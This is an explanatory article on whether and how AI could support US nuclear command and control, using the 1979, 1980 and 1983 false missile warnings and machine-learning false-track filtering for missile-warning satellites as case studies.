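# AI support for nuclear command and control in deciding and planning retaliation

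## How a decision to retaliate is made and where AI could assist

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and radio links through which a country's leaders learn of a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, estimates that the American version consists of roughly 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much of it dates from the Cold War, and the government is now replacing many of the parts. The Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and replacement together to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. The work coincides with rapid progress in artificial intelligence, so officers and analysts have had to ask which jobs inside NC3, if any, should be given to software that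 learns from data.

The outline of how a decision to retaliate is made is well established, but secrecy limits what can be said about it. The United States publishes neither its war plans nor its rules for certifying nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) equipment, so public accounts rely on doctrine, testimony, congressional papers and reconstructions by people who once worked in the field. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), by a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, gives one of the fullest reconstructions.

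The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) lists five functions that NC3 must perform. The first is detection, warning and "attack characterization", which means working out what is coming, where it came from and what it is aimed at. The second is adaptive planning, which means making or changing strike options during a crisis instead of choosing only from plans prepared beforehand. The other three are conferencing between the president and advisers, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces.

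All five are subject to two demands that specialists call "always/never". Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Hays calls these positive control (assured use on command) and negative control (no use without presidential authorisation). The two demands conflict. For example, an electronic lock on a warhead makes unauthorised use harder but adds a step that could fail when the order is genuine. Any proposal to add AI has to be judged against both demands, and a tool that helps meet one can easily make the other harder to meet.

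### From detection to order

Infrared satellites in high orbits, part of the Space-Based Infrared System, would probably detect an attack first. They monitor the globe for the heat from rising missiles' plumes. Large radars then track the missiles in flight. Radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain cover the short routes over the Arctic, while those in Massachusetts and California cover the sea approaches for missiles launched from submarines. There is a gap to the south, where the United States closed its radars in Texas and Georgia, and Hays reports that analysts worry an attacker could exploit it.

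The two-sensor rule, which officials call "dual phenomenology", requires an attack assessment to draw on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. This makes a false alarm less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites and the radars each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely showing an attack on a given day. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so on the same day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A fault in a computer that handles both streams of data would break that independence, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in computers, not sensors.

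The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines these readings with data from detectors of nuclear explosions to help establish whether an attack on North America, or on US assets or allies, is happening. People still make that judgement. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes present warning systems as semi-automated, in that machines detect and track while human operators interpret.

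If the operators take the readings seriously, a series of scripted emergency conferences follows over secure lines. According to Hays, the early conferences assess the warning data, a missile attack conference then confirms the details of the launch and reviews the options, and an execution conference oversees sending the orders. The participants include the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces.

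In the United States, only the president can decide to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The National Security Council first put this "sole authority" in writing in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Advisers can give their views, but the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to a Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority. A military aide stays nearby with a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these or, if time allows, ask US Strategic Command for an alternative.

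The president then confirms their identity using codes on a card called the "biscuit", which the president carries at all times. The Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM then turn the decision into short encrypted messages and send them simultaneously by satellite, ordinary radio, and aircraft that trail long antennas to transmit at the very low frequencies that reach submerged submarines. The crews who receive the messages authenticate them again, and no crew member can act alone. Bombers can still turn back after take-off, but missiles cannot be recalled once launched.

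### The minutes available

According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russian territory, and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental attacks and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. To respond before the warheads damaged its forces or command system, the United States would have to complete every step from detection to launch within that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose.

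If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the president gets fewer than ten of them to decide, the other steps take more than 20. With a missile that arrives in 15 minutes, those steps would leave the president no time, so either the staff would have to shorten them or the missile would hit before the president could decide. If faster software shortened the assessment by two minutes, a president who would otherwise have eight minutes could have a quarter more time to think. But the staff would have to pass those two minutes on to the president, and the technology does not guarantee that they would.

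This pressure applies only to launch on warning, which means ordering retaliation after sensors report an attack but before the weapons land. Riding out an attack means waiting until the weapons have landed before deciding, possibly hours later. A country can wait only if it has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can still retaliate after being hit. The United States has this in its submarines at sea and in bombers that have left their bases. Waiting also requires a command system that survives the attack, which is why there are flying command posts. Missiles in fixed silos are the most at risk if a country waits.

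Sources use the terms for launch options inconsistently. Hays uses "launch on tactical warning" for a reply based on sensor evidence and "launch under attack" for a reply after the first detonations. The Congressional Research Service uses "launch under attack" for launching US weapons promptly, before most of the incoming warheads explode, which covers much of what Hays calls "launch on tactical warning". The Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that it keeps the ability to launch during an ongoing attack but does not rely on doing so, because its forces can withstand an initial strike. It added that the most plausible scenarios would leave time for full deliberation. Hays, however, thinks the public evidence does not show which of the three replies US plans mainly assume, and that the ambiguity is deliberate.

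Critics of prompt launch say that a president without the option would have to wait for better information, and that the Cold War false alarms show haste could have started a nuclear war. Defenders reply that a president can always choose to wait, that a president and advisers today would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that an enemy who must plan for both a prompt launch and a delayed response is easier to deter. Their case depends a good deal on the second claim, which is an empirical one about how people read bad data under pressure. The choice between launching promptly and waiting also affects how useful AI would be, since a leader firmly committed to riding out an attack has much less need of a system that saves two minutes.

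Command systems differ among nuclear states. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, group Russia with the United States because both have decades-old networks of hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker. Russia also has Perimeter, a system for retaliating if its leaders are dead. China's network is simpler and has less old hardware to refit, so it can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan assign decisions to collective bodies. In India, the prime minister chairs the Political Council, which an Executive Council supports. Pakistan's National Command Authority is also under the prime minister, but its Strategic Plans Division runs nuclear affairs in practice. Both countries keep their command hubs near the political centre and have less infrastructure than the larger powers, which raises the worry that a single strike or failure could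 disable the whole system.

### Where software fits on the timeline

Machine learning produces software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It could be used at several points in a decision to retaliate, and the risks differ greatly between them.

| Point on the timeline | Kind of software | What it does | US status on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
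| Detection, tracking, assessment | Sensor fusion | Combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is happening | Semi-automated systems in service; learned versions in development |
| Assessment and conferences | Decision support | Organises information, forecasts or options for a person who decides | In development |
| From detection to impact | Battle management | Assigns sensors, defences and forces to tasks while an attack is under way | Commanders want AI for missile defence |
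| The president's choice | Adaptive planning tools | Help planners make or change strike options during a crisis | Planners do this work now; faster AI-assisted work is an aim |
| Transmission | Message routing | Finds a fast and secure path for an order | Proposed |

Sensor fusion is the earliest step at which AI could assist, and the one with the most advocates. Hays hopes that AI could clarify warning data early enough to allow longer conferences with more people, provided the algorithms filter out decoys, atmospheric effects and false signals planted by hackers while preserving separate confirmation from independent sensors. This condition is hard to meet. If one learned model combines the infrared and radar data into a single figure, such as "97 per cent likely to be an attack", the officer reading it can't tell whether two sensors agreed or one strong signal swamped a weak one. Any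 flaw in the model also affects both data streams, so the one-in-a-million calculation above no longer applies. Showing the fused estimate beside the separate sensor readings would avoid much of this problem, but it would give the officer more to read.

The older infrared satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, but the Pentagon is now adding larger numbers of new satellites with cheaper sensors, some of which have not. Hays asks how much weight the lower-quality data should get, given that a report from the certified satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. Somebody has to set that weight, either in a written procedure or when training a model.

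Decision support raises a different difficulty because it involves interpreting events as well as detecting them. Software may establish that a missile has been launched, but whether the launch is a threat depends on the political and military situation, which Agahi doubts AI systems understand well enough. More ambitious tools would simulate how an adversary might respond to each US move, but there is no record of nuclear wars against which to check such forecasts. Hays rates even the automated sorting and ranking of information in command centres as a medium risk, because it changes what leaders see and may bias what they decide. He places launch-on-warning decisions that rely on opaque models among the high risks, and maintenance forecasts and training simulators among the lowest.

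Battle management takes place while the president deliberates and mostly concerns defence. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior US military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. One reason is counter-manoeuvring, which means changing one's own movements and assignments in response to an opponent's moves, including course changes by weapons in flight. Unlike a ballistic warhead, which follows a predictable arc, a hypersonic glide vehicle can turn, so the estimate of its target may shift several times, and each shift may call for a different radar or interceptor. Hays describes proposals for AI that would pass tracking from one sensor to another as this happens, even under attack or jamming.

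### Rules, learned models and language models

Automation in nuclear warning is about as old as the missile age. In the 1950s the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors towards bombers. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System filtered cluttered radar returns automatically, and by the 1970s Defense Support Program satellites distinguished missile plumes from the background by their infrared signature. Hays rightly treats these systems as ancestors of present proposals, but they fail in a different way from the systems now proposed. In a rule-based program, engineers choose the thresholds for properties such as brightness, speed and heading. When the program raises a false alarm, they can find the rule that caused it and change it.

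A learned model has no such list. Its developers train it on many labelled examples of missiles and other things, adjusting a large number of internal values until its outputs match the labels. The model may pick up distinctions that no engineer would have thought to write down, but it may also pick up coincidental patterns in the examples. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers have to rely on test launches, space launches and simulations. Any prediction of how the model would behave in a real attack, with jamming and decoys, is therefore partly a guess.

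Language models, which are trained to take in and produce text, could summarise intelligence reports or draft options for a planner. Saltini and colleagues report that two of the companies that make these models already work with the US nuclear weapons establishment. OpenAI supplies reasoning models to researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, and Anthropic has a classified project with the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate its model's capabilities and risks in the nuclear domain. Saltini and colleagues infer from these partnerships and STRATCOM's stated priorities that the integration of advanced AI into NC3 is very probably under way. This inference seems hasty, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not run the warning system or the president's conferences, and a model used at the laboratories may never be used in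 either.

### What US commanders say they want, and what they have

General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until 2025, made the fullest public case for AI support. He told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI "will enhance" decisions but must never make them (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, 2024). TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports an example he gave a month later. Cotton said that if a president told him what he wanted done, he would now have to ask for "a couple of hours" to work out how, but he would rather ask for "a couple of minutes" and come back with options. He had in mind AI that would help with planning, process surveillance data and track the status of his own forces, and he ruled out anything like the computer in the film *WarGames*.

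In written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, Cotton said STRATCOM would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". AI would stay subordinate to human authority, and a human would remain "in the loop" for the actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decision. Because it includes "informing", the commitment covers the warning and the options that precede the president's choice. On a panel that year, which TWZ also reported, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force offered a narrower assurance that a human, the president, will always decide whether to use the weapon. That assurance would hold even if software shaped everything the president saw beforehand.

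On the same panel, Major General Ty Neuman, who directed plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, wanted AI to choose the quickest and safest path for an order, because a human operator facing signals in a hundred directions could not tell which paths an enemy had compromised. He also wanted a human in the loop to make sure the transmitted data was right. But an operator who cannot judge the paths can check that a message arrived intact, not whether the AI chose a good route.

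Admiral Richard Correll took over STRATCOM in December 2025 and has taken the same position. In March 2026 he told a House subcommittee that AI was among the technologies changing the character of war, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. At an intelligence conference later, covered in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that AI would help people with key decisions, not replace them, and named warning, decision support and wargaming as uses. He also conceded that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in moving new technology from demonstration into service.

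These are statements of intent, and independent assessments suggest that actual use is more limited. In January 2026 Hays found that STRATCOM had begun exploring uses of AI but that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use it at critical decision points in NC3. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They noted that some nuclear work continued, including AI for the cybersecurity of NC3.

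Even without a decision to put AI into nuclear command, a tool the Pentagon buys for conventional operations can end up feeding information into nuclear ones, because most NC3 systems serve both. Cotton recognised this problem in 2024, when he asked for research into the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions, along with cascading effects and unexpected behaviour. Correll's account of his sources suggests one way this could happen. STRATCOM depends on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and he expects AI to flag signs of change there long before a human analyst could. A learned model in an intelligence office could thus influence how officers interpret the first ambiguous signal, even if every program in the warning system were 30 years old.

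## The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

People who favour AI in early warning often cite the false alarms of the Cold War. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several nuclear false alarms, and suggests that software could recognise when a faulty sensor is behind a warning. Enough is known about the causes of three alarms, in 1979, 1980 and 1983, to test that suggestion.

The 1979 and 1980 false warnings happened at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that assessed missile warnings from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. According to the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), infrared satellites and the newer coastal radars sent data directly to four command posts: NORAD's own, the Pentagon's, a reserve site in Maryland, and that of Strategic Air Command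 (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD also analysed the data from every sensor and sent its results to the other three posts. For a submarine attack, those posts could therefore compare NORAD's results with the data they received directly from the sensors.

Officers could call three levels of conference. A missile display conference brought in the duty officers, a threat assessment conference added senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have included the president. As of October 1980, nobody had convened a missile attack conference.

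### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed an attack by more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The main official account is a memorandum from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, preserved in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

The false attack came from a test, which according to the U.S. Space Force was meant to try out new warning software by simulating a world war on an off-line backup system. The simulation reached the live displays, and nobody established exactly how. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary, calls that a distortion and quotes NORAD's commander as admitting that the failure "could not be replicated". NORAD had earlier asked for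 a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

The operators could not immediately tell from the display that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a real one. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference ruled the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that eight minutes passed between the test data appearing and NORAD assessing that no attack was under way.

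Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Accounts differ on whether the alert went further. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter in a memorandum that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. His version probably deserves more weight because he wrote it within two weeks and had the military's reports, although he also had reason to be reassuring. *National Security Policy*, a State Department collection from the Office of the Historian, records that Carter wrote on the memorandum that the alarm "should have been reported to me immediately". David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, called the memorandum an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had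 happened.

Brown also wrote that a new rule against connecting the test computer without warning had made a recurrence impossible. Four months later, test data was treated as real twice in two days, for other reasons. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar site's computer treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position on 6 March. Officers recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted.

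### June 1980: stray digits in a routine message

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980 a screen at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose screens were clear. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as his instructions required at any sign of an attack. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the later timings. Six minutes after the first false reading, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

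Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly checked that its lines were open by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 might become 002 or 200. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, and its staff could not see what the other command posts were receiving.

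Hart and Goldwater found that every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern an attack would produce, and the posts were receiving different figures. It still took 32 minutes to close the conference. The Pentagon's duty officer had called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident, but under the standing procedures this also triggered the launch of Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

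During one of these false alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, may have believed for some minutes in an attack that the command posts had already begun to dismiss. Robert Gates, a later secretary of defense, had the story second-hand from Brzezinski and told it in his memoirs. In Gates's account, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him with a call at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the episode to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) puts it on 3 June 1980. June fits better, given the hour at which that alarm began and the numbers on SAC's screen.

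After 3 June, technicians installed a program to recognise and stop the error. On 6 June NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The error came back, and the program failed to catch it. SAC's crews started their engines again, and their alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. It also added checks on outgoing messages and a screen showing what it was sending, and changed the line test so that the test no longer resembled an attack warning. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers.

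*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), by Congress's auditors, concluded that both the November and June failures had been preventable. The remedy for the November failure, a separate test site, cost $16 million. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war, but in 1985 the GAO told Congress that US forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". No officer came close to ordering a launch, but under SAC's rule crews started their bombers before anyone had compared the warning with the sensors.

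### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The evidence for the Soviet alarm is thinner. Moscow has not published an official record, and most of the story comes from interviews that Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, gave after the Cold War. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite warning system alerted his bunker south of Moscow that the United States had launched a land-based missile, and then four more. Petrov recalled that the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

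About five minutes after the first signal, by his own account, Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would fire far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system, which he knew had been rushed into service. Ground radars had not detected any missiles either, but this was weak evidence at first because real missiles would still have been below the horizon. Petrov later said he had not been sure the alarm was false.

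The usual explanation is that the satellite system misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile plumes. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, since his job was to assess the warning and pass it on, and there is no public evidence that Soviet nuclear forces went on alert. But relations with the United States were very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

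### How much an alarm proves

Officers in all three cases had to judge how likely an attack was, given the alarm. Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of something after new evidence arrives, shows why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack in a given hour is 1 in 100,000 before any alarm. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 hour in 10,000.

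In 10 million such hours, about 100 would contain an attack, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. The remaining hours would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Of the 1,099 alarms, 99 would be real, so a single alarm makes an attack about 9 per cent likely. The sensor is very good, but attacks are so rare that false alarms still outnumber real ones by about ten to one. The rate of 1 in 100,000 is called the base rate, and people who ignore it tend to trust alarms far too much.

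A second sensor with the same error rates can settle the matter, or it can add rather little:

| Second sensor | Real attacks remaining | False alarms remaining | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Also raises an alarm; errors independent | 98 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Also raises an alarm; repeats 10% of the first sensor's false alarms | 98 | 100 | About 50% |
| Stays silent; errors independent | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

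If the sensors' errors are independent, the second sensor repeats only one in 10,000 of the first one's false alarms, and agreement between them is close to proof of an attack. If it repeats one in ten, the chance that an attack is real when both sensors report one is no better than even. The value of sensor fusion therefore depends on how independent the sensors' errors are. Two sensors that share a computer, a software library or a set of training examples may agree because both are wrong for the same reason.

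Independence is also hard to demonstrate by testing. For agreement between the sensors to mean a 99 per cent chance of attack in this example, the second sensor could repeat at most about one in 1,000 of the first's false alarms. To be 95 per cent confident of that, engineers would need to observe roughly 3,000 false alarms without a repeat. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. At that rate, collecting 3,000 would take about 30 years. Designers therefore have to build independence in by keeping the sensors' physics, computers and software separate.

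The bottom row of the table is closest to what happened at NORAD. One sensor that detects nothing cuts the chance of an attack from 9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, provided that it was working and in a position to see the missiles. NORAD's satellites and radars met that condition in 1979 and 1980. Petrov's radars did not meet it in the first minutes, so he had to rely more on what he expected an American attack to look like.

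The result also depends heavily on the base rate of attack, which nobody can measure. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per hour, the probability of an attack after a single alarm from the same sensor would be about 91 per cent. Wright notes that tensions were low in November 1979 and that officers were sceptical from the start. They might have been much less sceptical of the same computer error during a confrontation.

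In those 18 months, about 13,000 hours, officers called four threat assessment conferences and there were no attacks. That is about one serious false alarm every 3,300 hours, three times the rate in the invented example. Computer errors caused two of the four. In the other two, the sensors had detected something real. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines as an exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible paths included "Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon".

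The remaining false warning came from a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit on 3 October 1979. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described listening to NORAD at four in the morning. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. The duty officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski and Brown, but held back because no second radar confirmed the track. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. People under pressure can easily misread that phrase, because a sensor can be working properly even when an attack is very unlikely.

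### Whether AI would have helped

In November 1979 AI would probably not have helped, because the screens showed a scenario designed to resemble a Soviet attack. A learned model trained largely on simulations might have classified it as a clear example of a real attack. The software Agahi suggests, which looks for faulty sensors, would have found none. A program that compared the display with the raw sensor data would have exposed the error, but that requires only a simple rule, and people made the comparison within a minute. The separate test computer that NORAD had asked for would have prevented the alarm.

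The chip that failed in June 1980 was in the equipment that sent out the results of the analysis. Even if a better model had interpreted the satellite or radar data correctly, the chip would have corrupted the result on the way to SAC. A learned anomaly detector monitoring the outgoing messages might have detected the stray 2s. Engineers later added a cyclic redundancy check, a standard calculation that reveals altered digits in a message, which would also have detected them. The failure of the first automatic fix on 6 June also shows that another layer of software may not work when it is needed.

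The case for AI is much stronger for 1983, because the satellite system mistook sunlit cloud for missile plumes. A model trained on many examples of such cloud might well have distinguished the two better than the Soviet software did, but it would have needed those examples first, and the system was new. The falling rocket of October 1979 is a similar case, since a classifier could have compared its track with those of other objects leaving orbit. Current warning software is meant to reduce errors of this kind. Agahi describes AI that would compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, but Hart and Goldwater reported in 1980 that US satellites already did this. They also described a problem that remains today, which is that a detector sensitive enough to miss nothing will pick up a great deal that is harmless.

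Some critics make the opposite claim, that AI would have made such alarms worse. That depends on which data the AI received and what officers could still see. In November 1979 the raw sensor data showed no launches, so a model using it would have reported a low chance of attack. A model using NORAD's processed data could have reported a high chance, and officers who saw only that figure could not have made the comparison that exposed the error. In June 1980 one clue was that the command posts were receiving different numbers, and software that merged them into a single picture would have removed that clue. The random 2s in those numbers also looked absurd, whereas a learned model can produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable. In 1983 Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew its defects, and an officer with a better-regarded machine might have deferred to it.

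The critics' case also relies on the idea that people are good at catching false alarms. Brown shared this view and assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. The evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the record contains only alarms that somebody caught. A badly misjudged alarm might have started a nuclear war that left nobody to record the mistake. There were also only four threat assessment conferences, and officers tossing a coin would have had a 1 in 16 chance of judging all four correctly. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the outcome could have been worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the computer errors. He also thought that officials who blamed a cheap chip or the wrong tape were avoiding deeper faults in how they had designed the system.

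The record is incomplete in other ways. NORAD kept no count of false messages from its computers before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate two or three a year. According to the GAO, false events had not stopped by 1985. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report on the repairs, was released in January 2025 with its passage on the new warning procedures still withheld. There is also no record of how the sensors perform in a real attack, so nobody could check the 99 per cent detection rate in the example.

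In response to the June alarms, Odom sent Brzezinski a memorandum, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, asking for an outside investigation of NORAD's computers. He also wanted a command system that could survive a very large attack, so that the president could choose when to respond instead of having to decide within "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

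## Machine learning in US missile warning

In 1983, the Soviet satellite system raised a false alarm because it could not distinguish sunlit cloud from missile plumes. American crews deal with this kind of error every day. According to a news release from the Space Force's procurement command, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Operators examine and dismiss these false alarms, which do not reach the president. The Space Force has paid for machine-learning software to remove most of them. The Pentagon has since asked companies for a more ambitious system that would merge satellite, radar and intelligence data.

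### From a hot pixel to a warning

Both projects deal with sensor fusion, which begins with detecting a signal. An infrared sensor produces images in which each pixel records heat. A program subtracts the expected background, such as warm ground or cloud, and flags any pixel still brighter than a set threshold. Suppose an image has a million pixels and noise pushes any given pixel over the threshold once in every million images. Images will then contain one false detection on average. A higher threshold would remove most of these, but it would also miss the dimmest missiles.

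The program next has to match detections that belong to the same object. Within one sensor's images, it predicts where an object should appear next and looks for a detection nearby. It compares positions across sensors. Suppose a satellite places an object 100 km from its launch point, with a typical error of 10 km, and a radar places one at 112 km, with a typical error of 5 km. If the errors are independent, two readings of a single object would typically differ by √(10² + 5²), or about 11 km. A gap of 12 km is normal for one object, while a gap of 60 km would suggest two.

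To estimate the object's path, the program weights each reading by one over the square of its error, so the radar here counts four times as much as the satellite. The combined position is (100 + 4 × 112) ÷ 5, or about 110 km, and its error is about 4.5 km, smaller than either sensor's own. A Kalman filter, a standard method dating from 1960, repeats this calculation with every new reading and uses the laws of motion to carry the estimate forward between readings. This works very well for a warhead coasting under gravity, but less well for a weapon that can turn, because the prediction will often be wrong.

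The program then classifies the object as a missile, an aircraft, a fire, a patch of bright cloud or something else, using either fixed rules or a learned model. Last, it assigns a confidence level to both the path and the classification. It calculates confidence in the path from the sensors' measured errors and the equations of motion. If a learned model classifies the object, it derives its confidence score from its training examples, so the score is unreliable if those examples are poor.

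Missile warning systems therefore rely mostly on physics and conventional statistics to match detections and estimate paths. Developers add learned models mainly to pick faint targets out of a cluttered background and to classify tracks, because nobody can write good rules for those tasks. Learned models may also help match detections when many objects fly close together.

### Software to remove false tracks

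The Space Force's project is called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. A team at Space Systems Command won $3 million for the idea in an internal competition in 2022, and the total budget later reached $5.4 million. C4ISRNET reported in January 2024 that Northrop Grumman was refining the software for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main US warning satellites. The software analyses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false in real time.

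In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, Sodders writes, the method cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real event. The company's own page, Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, gives a goal of 70 per cent and describes the training data as archived real and false tracks from SBIRS. Applied to the Space Force's monthly figures, the two rates would have these effects:

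| | No filter | 70% fewer false tracks | 80% fewer false tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks a month | 6,500 | About 1,950 | About 1,300 |
| Average time between tracks | 7 minutes | 22 minutes | 33 minutes |
| False tracks for each real one | 1,200 | 360 | 240 |

The filter would save operators a great deal of work, but any single track that got through it would still almost certainly be false.

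The claim that the software lost no real events is harder to assess, because Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the mix matched daily operations, about 83 were real, and finding no misses among them is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 3.5 per cent. If half the tracks were real, the limit would be about 0.006 per cent. Random misses at either rate would not hide a large attack, since most of the missiles would still show up. Systematic misses would be much worse, because the model could reject every missile of a type unlike anything in the archive.

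Public accounts also differ on what happens to a rejected track. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators". John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that the system would mark a doubtful track but still present it to an operator, who would decide. Hiding tracks saves operators time but prevents them from catching the software's mistakes. If the software only labels tracks, operators still have to look at all of them, and they may stop doing so if they come to trust the labels. Moving doubtful tracks to the bottom of a list would be a reasonable compromise.

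The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by March 2025. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the year it would enter use at SBIRS ground stations. There appears to be no public confirmation that it did, and in November 2026 Agahi was still describing what the technology could do "if successful". The public evidence shows only that developers have tested it on archived data.

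The Space Force is meanwhile replacing the ground system around the false-track software with FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* describes FORGE as a central place to process data from every warning satellite and eventually from ground radars. Space Operations Command announced that a Colorado squadron, whose centre covers regional launches, accepted FORGE's data-processing software on 23 September 2025. The squadron that keeps the round-the-clock national watch is due to start using FORGE by early 2027. Neither account mentions whether the false-track software will move to FORGE.

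### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies to propose products for its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a project on space and missile threats. Responses were due by 24 September. The project is not a nuclear launch system, and its description does not mention nuclear forces. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) places it in the context of missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors.

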